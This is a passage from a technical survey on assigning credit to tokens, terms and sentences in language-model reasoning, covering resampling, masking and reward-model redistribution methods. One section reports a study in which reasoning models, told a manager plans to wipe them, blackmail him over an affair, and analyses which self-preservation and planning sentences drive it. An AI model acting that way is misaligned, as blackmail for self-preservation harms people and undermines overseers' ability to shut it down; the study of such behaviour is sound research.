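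They then drew fresh continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each wrong solution, to avoid measuring a token's effect with the same samples used to select it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. Of the 358 solutions that contained at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer. In one of these, by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

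Some of the cliffs are probably false positives. Between 9% and 48% of them, depending on the model, are tokens that the model had given a probability above 99%. By the formula above, such a token can't change the success rate by more than one percentage point if the same policy and sampling settings produce the continuations, but a drop must be at least 18 points to count as a cliff. Chance could easily produce such cases, because the test flags about 3 tokens in 1,000 even where the success rate stays constant near one half, and a long solution contains hundreds of tokens.

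### Rare tokens

It would be convenient if a token's probability indicated its credit, since the model computes that probability anyway. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested this at the start of the response. For each problem they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced one of them, and let the model write the rest as usual. In mathematical solutions these tokens are mostly openers such as "First", "Let" and "To". Four of their results on GSM8K, another set of grade-school problems, are:

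| Model | Probability of the top token | Ratio to the 20th token | Correct after the top token | Correct after the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.3% | 51,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 77.3% | 14 million | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.4% | 260,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B, instruction-tuned | 99.5% | 3.1 million | 96.7% | 96.6% |

A token's rarity does not measure its credit. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the top token was about a thousand to ten million times as probable as the 20th, but the success rates differed by at most 6.3 percentage points.

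The rare openers did slightly worse in all nine comparisons, so probability is somewhat informative. It was more informative for the base version of Gemma4-31B, before instruction tuning, where accuracy fell from 70.0% after the top token to 55.3% after the 20th. These results are also averages over many problems, so an opener that helps on some problems and hurts on others could look neutral. An unusual opening word is also easier to recover from than an unusual digit in the middle of a calculation.

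Evidence from later positions supports the same conclusion. In the GPT-4o example, Abdin and colleagues underlined the tokens with a probability of at most 0.1 to show that they were not the same as the pivotal tokens. Ko and colleagues found that 25% to 42% of their cliff tokens were the model's most probable choice at a position where it was uncertain. Under the formula, a rare token can have a large advantage, depending on how the alternatives would have turned out.

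*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces some of a base model's tokens with those preferred by a version trained through reinforcement learning. Choosing the positions by how much training had changed a token's log-probability worked better than choosing them by the base model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. Entropy tended to select transition words such as "Thus", while the change in log-probability selected more specifically mathematical tokens.

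### Returning to the same state

All these tests have to restore the model to its state just before it generated the token. As a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. Most credit studies discard these results and later feed the prefix back in as a new prompt. The text is identical, but the computer may add numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. A tiny change in a probability can change which token the program samples, and the rest of the continuation may then differ too.

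Matteson measured the effect in June 2026 by estimating the credit of the same tokens three times:

1. The first pass resumed from the results stored when the model originally wrote the response.
2. The second pass repeated the first exactly. Any disagreement between the two is a noise floor that exists even without re-feeding.
3. The third pass cleared the stored results and fed the prefix back in as text.

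All three used the same random seeds. The problems came from GSM8K, and the models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and Phi-4-mini. Matteson tested only close decisions, where the most probable token was less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. Matteson mainly measured how often an estimate changed sign between passes, treating zero as a separate sign and excluding tokens whose estimate was zero in every pass.

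For the last two columns of the table, Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value, as a study of critical tokens might, and compared the selections. The overlap is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

| Model and setting | Sign changed after re-feeding | Sign changed in exact repeat | Overlap after re-feeding | Overlap in exact repeat |
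|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $K = 4$ | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $K = 8$ | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, $K = 16$ | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one greedy continuation | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GRPO-trained Qwen model, $K = 4$ | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, $K = 4$ | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |

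An exact repeat changed the sign of a token's estimate 9% to 23% of the time, and re-feeding changed it 14 to 28 percentage points more often. Part of this difference comes from the counting rule, because re-feeding can turn a zero estimate into a nonzero one and so add a token to the count. When Matteson counted only tokens with a nonzero estimate in the first pass, the difference was 7 to 21 points.

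Few of the changes were reversals from positive to negative credit or from negative to positive. Reversals made up 0.5% to 6.2% of estimates after re-feeding and 0% to 5.9% in the exact repeat. In most of the other changes, an estimate moved to or from zero, which a single different answer can cause when $K = 4$.

The errors also went in both directions about equally. In the main experiment, re-feeding shifted the average credit by −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averages over many tokens are therefore largely reliable, but selection by threshold is not, because a small error can move a token across the threshold. Whenever two selections disagreed about a token, at least one of its estimates was within $1/K$ (the weight of a single answer) of the threshold.

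The fix is to use software that adds numbers in the same order no matter how it groups the requests. Matteson reran part of the main experiment with these "batch-invariant" routines, which run somewhat slower. All three passes then gave identical estimates for all 395 tokens, so rounding explains the whole effect in that setting. Where these routines aren't available, Matteson recommends resuming from the stored results. He also recommends always reporting how much the results differ when the same measurement is repeated exactly.

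This fix makes a measurement repeatable but not precise. The three passes agreed because they shared their random seeds. New seeds would give different estimates, still with a standard error of up to about 0.35 at $K = 4$. For a token with no true credit and a success rate near one half, two estimates with independent seeds would differ in sign 71% of the time under Matteson's counting rule. Sampling error, which only more continuations can reduce, can thus be larger than the replay noise.

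The experiment covered one type of problem, one software version and one type of graphics processor. Matteson did not compare re-fed passes with each other, so it is unknown how much they vary.

### Replacing a term

A word or name often consists of several tokens, and changing one of them may not produce a meaningful alternative. Suppose a researcher wants to compare "Victoria" with "New South Wales" after "It lies in the state of". If the researcher forces only "New", the policy might complete it as "New York", and the result would be an average over all the names the policy samples that begin with "New". To test "New South Wales", the researcher has to cut the text before the first token of "Victoria", force all the tokens of "New South Wales", and start the continuations after the last one.

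If credit is measured against the policy's own choices, a term's credit is the sum of its tokens' advantages, because the success rate after each token is also the rate before the next. In the Canberra example, the phrase "state of Victoria" has a credit of −0.5, all of which comes from "state".

A model can also often write the same word with different tokens. If a researcher bars the single token "Victoria", the model may still write the word as "Vict" and "oria". *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a task where models had to replace a given word. Sometimes the output had new token numbers but spelled the original word. Comparing only the token numbers would count these outputs as successful replacements, so the check has to compare the text as well.

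Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. Ruan and colleagues could reuse the critical tokens found with Qwen2.5-7B for two other Qwen models, which split text the same way, but not for OLMo2-7B, which splits it differently. If a term is labeled as a span of characters, the label doesn't depend on token boundaries, although the term's credit may still differ between models.

Grammar limits which terms can replace each other. If "an hour" becomes "an minute", a lower score may reflect the wrong article rather than the wrong duration, so the replaced unit should include the article. A replacement can also clash with later words, such as a plural verb after a noun that is now singular. If the policy rewrites the text after the replacement, it can adapt that text to the new term, but it can't repair the words before it. For example, to correct "Canberra is in the state of New South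 Wales", the replacement has to include "state", because Canberra is in a territory.

The choice of alternative also matters. Almost any response changes course after a sufficiently strange word, so an improbable alternative can make an ordinary token look decisive. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, therefore used only tokens that the model was reasonably likely to write. At each position in responses by GPT-3.5, they sampled continuations after every such token and weighted the results by that token's probability. They still found large changes in the final answer at unexpected places, including punctuation marks and a choice between "that" and "who".

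A probable alternative may also be too similar to the original. Ruan and colleagues give the example of replacing "calculate" with "determine", which leaves the answer correct. The same problem arises with multi-token terms when the second most probable first token begins another spelling of the same name. Sampling complete terms from the policy and discarding duplicates avoids this, but it is slow when the policy strongly prefers one term. If the policy writes "Victoria" 95% of the time, only about one sample in 20 is a different term. A researcher can instead supply a list of terms of the same kind, such as the Australian states. The credit then measures how "Victoria" compares with the other names on that list, including some that the policy would almost never write.

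## Replacing a whole sentence, compared with replacing a term

A researcher can test a sentence much like a token, by comparing a branch that keeps it with one in which the policy writes a new sentence and continues to a final answer. Because the policy writes the whole replacement, several words can change together. Later work on this test mostly builds on *Thought Anchors*, which is named after its term for sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a solution.

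The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had it try 1,000 competition problems ten times each, chose 10 that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. These 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The model wrote 100 continuations from the start of each sentence, regenerating that sentence and everything after it. For comparison, the researchers used the continuations from the start of the next sentence, which keep the original sentence.

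Let $p(A \mid S)$ be the distribution of final answers when the model continues after sentence $S$. Let $p(A')$ be the distribution when it starts again just before $S$ and writes some sentence $T$ instead. The resampling importance of $S$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A') \,\|\, p(A \mid S)\big] = \sum_a p(A' = a)\,\log \frac{p(A' = a)}{p(A = a \mid S)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Like the advantage, it compares the situation before and after a unit, but it accounts for every possible answer, not only the success rate.

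### Sentences that the model keeps reproducing

Suppose a solution has just stated that there are 12 boxes of 4 eggs. The next sentence will nearly always be some version of "That makes 48 eggs," because the earlier text largely determines it. Resampling from just before such an overdetermined sentence reveals little about the sentence's effect, since most of the replacements are near-copies.

Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the replacements that differ in meaning:

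$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \,\|\, p(A \mid S)\big]$$

The researchers used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They counted $T$ as different if the cosine similarity between the two lists was below 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

Resampling importance and counterfactual importance can differ greatly. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the original sentence and 20% of the time after a different one, and all other attempts end in the same wrong answer. Suppose also that 95% of the replacements are near-copies of the original. The success rate before the sentence is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, so the resampling importance is 0.003, while the counterfactual importance is 0.83. A very probable token has a small advantage for the same reason.

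*Thought Anchors* warns in an appendix that resampling importance may overestimate the importance of overdetermined sentences. With exact probabilities, it underestimates their importance instead. If near-copies lead to the same answers as the original, resampling importance can't exceed counterfactual importance multiplied by the share of replacements that differ, which is 5% here.

The filter makes the estimate less precise. In this example it leaves only 5 of the 100 continuations, and a success rate of 20% estimated from five samples has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The researchers themselves warn about cases with fewer than ten different replacements, and Du and colleagues raise the same objection.

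The similarity threshold also has problems. The researchers set it at the median similarity for all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their meaning. An embedding model may also rate "That makes 48 eggs" and "That makes 46 eggs" as nearly identical, in which case the filter would discard replacements that show why a calculation matters.

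A model may restate a removed idea later, so Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to intervene before the content stops reappearing. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They then measure importance using only continuations in which the content never reappears.

The experiment used four reasoning models in a fictional company. The model reads emails showing that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair, and it sometimes threatens to expose the affair. For each model, the researchers took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the categories.

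A continuation in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. If the idea of blackmail is absent only from continuations that contain another solution, that solution may explain part of the change in the outcome.

### Which sentences mattered

*Thought Anchors* used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight categories. Calculations were the most common, at 32.7%, but planning and "uncertainty management" sentences had higher counterfactual importance. Uncertainty management includes expressions of doubt and decisions to go back.

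An older test gives a different result. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, and by this measure calculations mattered most. The two measures differ, for example, on a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three places. Its chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. The forced-answer test did not show this rise, because the model had chosen the right method but had not yet carried it out.

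The same researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ten problems and found similar differences between categories. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to invented criminal cases in a five-day project, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*. They chose 18 cases on which the verdict varied between attempts. The influential sentences in these cases mostly recalled facts, perhaps because a verdict depends more on weighing evidence than on choosing an approach.

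Du and colleagues ran a larger study in which three Qwen3 models each answered 180 mathematics problems ten times. In the smallest model's solutions, about 2% of steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 0.1.

| Study | Model | Material | Most influential categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thought Anchors* | Qwen 14B and Llama 8B, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 10 competition problems | Planning, uncertainty management |
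| JeaniceK and colleagues | Llama 70B | 18 criminal cases | Recalling facts |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode off | Mathematics, correct solutions | Uncertainty management, self-checking |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode on | Mathematics, correct solutions | Calculation, uncertainty management |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, both modes | Mathematics, incorrect solutions | Stating the final answer |

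Uncertainty management recurs in the mathematical studies, but planning doesn't rank first in any of the groups that Du and colleagues tested. Part of the reason may be that they divided solutions at blank lines, so one step can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows it. They also used a different measure, and point out that KL divergence has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. KL divergence can also be high when the success rate hasn't changed, for example if a sentence makes the model answer 17 instead of 21 and both are wrong. Training requires credit with a sign, so a KL score can't serve as a sentence's credit, though it can help locate sentences for closer study.

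Studies of attention offer weaker support for the role of planning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies sentences that certain parts of a 7-billion-parameter model attend to from much later in the solution, and finds that many of them plan or reflect. Its method for identifying them doesn't involve replacing sentences. *Thought Anchors* finds a correlation of only 0.22 between this kind of attention score and a sentence's measured effect on later sentences, and notes that a sentence's position also affects the score.

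### Masking and deleting

Replacement requires new continuations, which are slow to generate. *Beyond Uniform Credit* avoids them by keeping the rest of the response and covering one span with padding tokens. If $r$ is the reasoning, $r_{-k}$ the same reasoning with span $k$ covered, and $a$ the answer that the response gave, the importance of the span is

$$I_k = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-k})$$

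For each span, the model only has to compute the probability of the answer given the altered text, which takes one pass. The method tests up to ten spans per response, usually calculations or sentences. Testing every token would take 200 to 500 passes.

Masking and resampling gave different results on grade-school mathematics. With masking, chains of equations made up 28.3% of the most important spans and 2.5% of the least important, while sentences that set up an equation were more common among the unimportant spans. The two results are compatible because masking finds the text that supplies the information for the answer, while resampling finds the choices that led the model to write that text.

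Masking a span can understate its contribution when the remaining text repeats the same information. In one solution to a problem about how many buffet dishes a man could eat, masking "36 − 10 + 2 = 28" had the smallest effect of any span. The paper attributes this to the subtraction being mechanical by then, but the next line was "Oliver can eat 28 dishes", so the answer was still available to the model.

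The size of the scores is hard to interpret. The paper reports drops of several hundred in log-probability, which is implausibly large for an answer that is one short number, so the ranking of spans is probably more reliable than the values. Longer spans also tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.56), so a sentence can seem more important than a term simply because masking it hides more text.

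The measure uses the answer the model actually gave, so a high score doesn't mean that a span was correct. Spans in wrong solutions scored slightly higher on average than those in right ones. In 3.5% of cases, masking a span made the model's answer more probable.

Using the scores as training weights raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points in three models, although the gain at the end of training was statistically significant in only one. The extra passes made training 32% to 74% slower. Accuracy on programming problems did not improve consistently. The paper suggests that this is because a program's correctness depends on many parts at once, and because the rules for finding spans looked for arithmetic and missed loops and conditions.

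Deleting a sentence moves the later text forward to close the gap. Masking it keeps every token in its place but puts a run of padding in the middle of the text, which does not occur in the pretraining data. Deletion is often more natural for a sentence than for a term. For example, the Canberra response is still fluent and true without its third sentence: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. It was founded in 1913. It is a fine place to visit."

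Deleting a sentence also measures its credit against a different baseline than replacing it does. If the shortened response scores 0.7 (another invented number), the false sentence has a credit of −0.5 relative to no sentence, compared with −0.6 relative to the correct location. A true but dull sentence could have positive credit relative to deletion but negative credit relative to the sentence the policy would usually write there.

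Sentences can also substitute for each other. If a solution states the same result twice, masking only one statement may have no effect, though masking both would have an effect. *MASS* (2026) is a training method in which a teacher model reads a reference solution with some spans masked. Because spans can be redundant, it masks different combinations of them and estimates each span's Shapley value, rather than testing each span in isolation.

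### When a sentence works better than a term

Replacing a single term in "It lies in the state of Victoria" can't give Canberra's correct location, because both "state of" and "Victoria" have to change. Replacing "in" with "outside" makes the sentence true but doesn't tell the user where Canberra is.

Replacing the whole sentence with the correct one makes both changes at once, but the resulting credit is assigned to all seven words of the original, including the four that both versions share ("It lies in the"). A replacement about another subject, such as "It has a large artificial lake", might score just as well, and comparing it with the original would not reveal the error.

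The phrase "state of Victoria" would be a better unit than either the single term or the sentence. But a researcher has to find it first, and even this short sentence contains 28 spans of one or more words.

A sentence is also easier to judge than a token. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that even people find a single token hard to score, because it often has no clear meaning. For example, someone can check the claim "It was founded in 1913" but not the word "in" by itself. The advantage is smaller when the token is a name or number, which can be plainly wrong in context.

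Replacing a whole sentence usually causes fewer grammatical problems than replacing a term, because agreement and articles mostly operate within sentences. The new sentence may still not fit the argument around it. In the blackmail experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text in 24.5% of cases, and sentences taken from the same model's other responses had none in 27.6%. Sentences that the model wrote for that exact place had no effect in 11.4%.

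### When a term works better than a sentence

Now suppose the response contains a longer sentence with one wrong number: "Canberra, a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne, was founded in 1915 and became the seat of parliament in 1927." Everything is right except "1915", which should be "1913". The response scores 0.6 as written and would score 0.9 with the right year. The sentences the policy usually writes at this point contain less information and lead to an average score of 0.55.

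The term "1915" has a credit of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 relative to the right year. The sentence as a whole has a credit of 0.6 − 0.55 = +0.05, because its correct details outweigh the error. If training applied the sentence's credit to every token, it would make the wrong year slightly more probable.

The policy might write the same sentence with the right year, and comparing the two would reveal the error. But the similarity filter would probably discard this replacement as a near-copy. So although the filter helps with overdetermined sentences, it can remove the most useful evidence of small factual errors.

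Opposing choices can dilute a sentence's credit, as length can. A sentence with one very good choice and one very bad one can have credit near zero, just as pivotal token search misses a segment with two opposite changes. Using larger units hides more of these cases, while using smaller ones leaves more interactions between units to resolve.

### The cost of each unit

For a response of 400 tokens in 20 sentences, with 8 continuations on each of two branches, testing every token takes 400 × 2 × 8 = 6,400 continuations, and testing every sentence takes 20 × 2 × 8 = 320. The ratio, 20, is the average number of tokens per sentence. A mixed approach could test every sentence first, then every token in the two sentences with the largest credit.

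| What the researcher tests | Comparisons | Continuations | Tokens generated, at 200 per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 400 | 6,400 | 1,280,000 |
| Every sentence | 20 | 320 | 64,000 |
| Every sentence, then the 40 tokens of two sentences | 60 | 960 | 192,000 |

The mixed approach takes 15% as much compute as testing every token, but it will miss a wrong word in a sentence whose overall credit is close to zero, such as the one about 1915.

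A researcher can also use the saved continuations to reduce sampling error. With 6,400 continuations, a sentence-level test can run 160 per branch instead of 8. Near a success rate of one half, this reduces the standard error of each credit from 0.25 to about 0.06. Choosing a unit therefore partly means choosing between many imprecise scores and a few precise ones.

Resampling from each sentence instead of each token can make the test practical for long solutions. At the average solution length in *Thought Anchors*, 100 continuations from each sentence come to roughly 30 million tokens per solution, compared with nearly 900 million for 100 continuations from each token. Macar and colleagues still name the compute required as the main limitation of resampling sentences, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

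Requiring the new sentence to have a different meaning takes more tokens. If only one replacement in 20 differs in meaning from the original, a researcher needs about 160 attempts to find eight. At 20 tokens each, those attempts use 3,200 tokens, as many as the 16 continuations for that sentence. This assumes that the researcher checks each new sentence before letting the model continue.

### Finding where a sentence ends

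All these methods need a rule for dividing text into sentences, and full stops don't reliably mark where sentences end. The text "The total is 3.5 kg. Call math.floor(3.5)." has two sentences, but a program that splits at every dot produces five pieces, among them "5 kg." and "floor(3." Requiring a space after the dot fixes this case, but the program would still split "Dr. Smith" in two and separate "1." from its item in a numbered list.

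Researchers have used several rules:

- Du and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. This is simple, and it avoids the problem of dots, but the size of a step depends on how the model lays out its text. Qwen3 wrote from dozens to more than 100 steps per solution with thinking mode off, and from hundreds to more than 1,000 with it on.
- *AnchorCredit* (2026) uses both sentence-final punctuation and blank lines to divide a model's reasoning.
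- *Beyond Uniform Credit* searches for patterns such as "23 + 45 = 68" as well as sentence boundaries, which suits arithmetic better than code.
- Qiu and colleagues use SaT, a model trained to divide text into sentences. They chose it because punctuation rules depend on the language and fail on mathematics and code.

Qiu and colleagues compared three sizes of SaT when training a chat model with sentence-level rewards. The smallest gave the worst results, which they attribute to poor segmentation. The largest improved the final win rate by only 0.06% over the middle one and made training 19.7% slower. Better segmentation therefore helped only up to a point, although the benchmark used general requests and may not reveal errors that are common in code.

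In code, a statement or block is usually a more useful unit than a line. If a researcher replaces only the line that opens a loop, the indented lines below it may no longer make sense. A parser can find exactly where the block ends if the code is valid. In mathematics, a chain of equations can count as one sentence even though it contains several steps, so splitting it at each equals sign may be more informative. For a list, the natural unit is the whole item, including its number. Deleting an item may make an introduction such as "Here are three facts" false.

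Sentence boundaries have to match the model's tokens, but a single token may contain both a full stop and the line break after it. Qiu and colleagues record which characters each token covers and treat the token containing a sentence's last character as the end of that sentence.

The researcher also has to apply the same rule to the replacement. If the policy writes "It lies in the Australian Capital Territory and is a fine place to visit", this sentence combines the content of two original sentences. Keeping the original fourth sentence after it would repeat the opinion, and a lower score might then reflect the repetition. Letting the policy write the rest avoids this, but the comparison then covers more text than the sentence being tested.

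## Dividing a reward model's score among tokens and sentences

Reward redistribution divides the score that a reward model gives a whole response among the response's tokens or sentences. It requires no extra human labels. It also takes less computation than generating new continuations for every token or sentence, which is too slow to repeat for each response during training. Some methods use the reward model's scores for unfinished text, while others use its attention weights, its scores for text with gaps, or its gradients.

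### Differences between prefix scores

A reward model will return a number for half a response as readily as for a whole one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, credit each token with the change in score when the token is added. If $r_t$ is the score of the prompt with the first $t$ tokens of the response, and $r_0$ the score of the prompt alone, the credit is

$$c_t = r_t - r_{t-1}$$

RUDDER used the same subtraction but had to train a separate predictor first, whereas RED uses the existing reward model. To score a whole response, that model computes a hidden state at every token and normally converts only the last one into a score. RED converts all of them, which adds almost no computation.

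The same subtraction works at the ends of sentences. Here it is for the Canberra response, with invented scores for the unfinished versions:

| Text scored | Score | Credit of the newest sentence | Sum of credits from that sentence onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.3 | | |
| … "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| … "It was founded in 1913." | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
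| … "It lies in the state of Victoria." | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| … "It is a fine place to visit." | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The four credits add up to −0.1, which is the final score of 0.2 minus the prompt's score of 0.3. Every score in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The prompt's score remains, but it is the same for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect how those responses compare.

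### Why the average update stays the same

Reinforcement learning usually weights a token by the sum of the rewards from that token onward. With RED's credits, that sum is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k = r_T - r_{t-1}$$

The first term is the ordinary score of the whole response. The second is the score of the text before token $t$. It doesn't depend on which token the policy chose there, so it is a baseline and contributes nothing to the average update. RED therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as the undivided score, however good or bad the prefix scores are, and changes only the noise in the updates.

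"It was founded in 1913" has a credit of +0.2, but its tokens get a weight of −0.4 (last column of the table) because the false sentence comes later. Other responses that give the date and then the right location will push those tokens up, so the average over many responses is right. But within a single response, the division doesn't stop a later error from lowering the weight of a true sentence's tokens.

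It would protect the sentence if training weighted each part by its own credit alone. This is correct when every prefix score equals the value of the prefix, since the credit is then the advantage. Otherwise it changes the goal, and the policy learns to write whatever raises the score at once, regardless of what follows. Discounting, which multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, lies between the two:

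$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} c_k = \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T - r_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

The last term rewards high intermediate scores. It isn't a baseline, because it depends on token $t$ and the tokens after it. It vanishes only when $\gamma = 1$.

A baseline can also make updates noisier. Suppose a response is equally likely to score 0 or 1, regardless of its opening. With a baseline of 0.5, the squared weight (score minus baseline, squared) is always 0.25. Now suppose the baseline is the reward model's score for the opening, which is 2 for half of the openings and −1 for the other half. The squared weight then averages 2.5. The average update is the same with both baselines, but the updates are far noisier with the second.

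PPO's learned value function can repair this. It learns to predict the rewards still to come, which under RED are $V(s_t) - r_{t-1}$ on average. Subtracting that prediction gives

$$(r_T - r_{t-1}) - (V(s_t) - r_{t-1}) = r_T - V(s_t)$$

The prefix scores cancel, so RED would make no difference if the value function were accurate. Any gain it brings to PPO must come from helping while the value function is still wrong.

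### Can a reward model judge half a response?

RED can improve PPO's results substantially. On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to an average reward of 3.48 with RED, compared with 1.46 with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 preferred the RED model to the starting model in 59.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary PPO model. With other combinations of model and dataset, the gains were smaller or absent. RED raised Qwen2.5-7B's average reward on Nectar from 4.16 to 4.50, while LLaMA3-8B's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, fell from 79.0% to 78.5%.

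The RED paper also reports a test that added random noise to each token's credit, about as large as the spread of the credits, and corrected the final token to keep the total the same. Training still beat ordinary PPO. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, and the derivation explains it, because noise that preserves the total only adds another random baseline. But this result also means that the gains are weak evidence that RED's credits are accurate.

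A reward model's scores for unfinished text may well be inaccurate, because the model learns from people's comparisons of complete responses. It may give "Canberra is the capital of" a low score simply because the text breaks off, and the next token would then receive credit for finishing the sentence. Preference training doesn't correct such errors, because its loss uses only the scores of complete responses.

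### A reward model trained at sentence ends

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* proposes a way to bring those scores into training without the marked spans that some other reward models need. A sentence's reward is again a difference between two prefix scores, $\hat{r}_i = r_i - r_{i-1}$, where $r_i$ is now the score at the end of sentence $i$. The response's score is a weighted sum of the differences:

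$$r(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \hat{r}_i$$

If the weights were equal, the sum would be $w\,(r_n - r_0)$. A preferred and a rejected response share the same prompt, so $r_0$ would cancel when they are compared, leaving an ordinary response-level reward model. No set of preferences could then teach the model what the scores in the middle should be. In the Canberra table, the three middle scores could be 5, −3 and 40 and the total would still be −0.1.

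Qiu and colleagues therefore let the model learn the weights. It computes one list of numbers, $q$, from the whole response and another, $k_i$, from the text up to the end of each sentence. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

The weights are all positive, and a sentence gets a larger weight when the text up to its end is more like the whole response, by a learned measure of similarity. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the Canberra response would score −0.34, and changing any one of the three scores in the middle would change that total. Applying the usual preference formula to the totals then trains the score at every sentence end.

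The sentence-level reward model and a response-level one were both trained from Llama-3.1-8B on the same preferences for 64,000 prompts. RewardBench uses 2,985 examples to test whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The sentence-level model was 2.7% more accurate on average, and on reasoning it led the other models by more than 4%.

They then used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 judged the resulting model against five others on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. The length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's bias toward long answers.

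| Compared with | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Training with the response-level reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Training with a token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Training with differences between the response-level model's scores at sentence ends | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Training with the sentence-level model's total, paid at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |

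The advantage over response-level training nearly disappears after controlling for response length. With 805 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so 51.4% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

The fourth comparison applies RED at sentence ends, and it did only slightly better than no reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on full responses makes errors on incomplete ones. Those errors shouldn't change the average update, but they add noise, and the training algorithm here has no learned value function to cancel them. RED's original results fit this explanation. On Nectar with LLaMA-7B, RED added 2.0 to the average reward under PPO but only 0.3 under RLOO, which takes its baseline from the other responses to the prompt instead of a value function. Li and colleagues, however, attribute the difference to RLOO's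 dependence on the quality and variety of its samples.

The last comparison best isolates the effect of dividing the score, because both sides use the same reward model and differ only in when rewards are given. Rewarding each sentence won 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% with length controlled. It also reached higher scores with the same amount of training.

In a separate test, a Llama model generated several responses to each prompt and a reward model picked one. With 32 responses to choose from, the sentence-level reward model beat the alternatives by more than 5%. The test uses only each response's total score, so it shows that the sentence-level model ranks responses better but does not test whether its individual sentence scores are right.

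### Token scores inside a DPO model

Although DPO learns only from whole-response preferences, a model trained this way contains token scores. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive them. DPO's formula treats $\beta h(y)$ as the response's score, where $h(y)$ is the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so this score already splits into one term per token. For a policy that is optimal for some reward, each term equals

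$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

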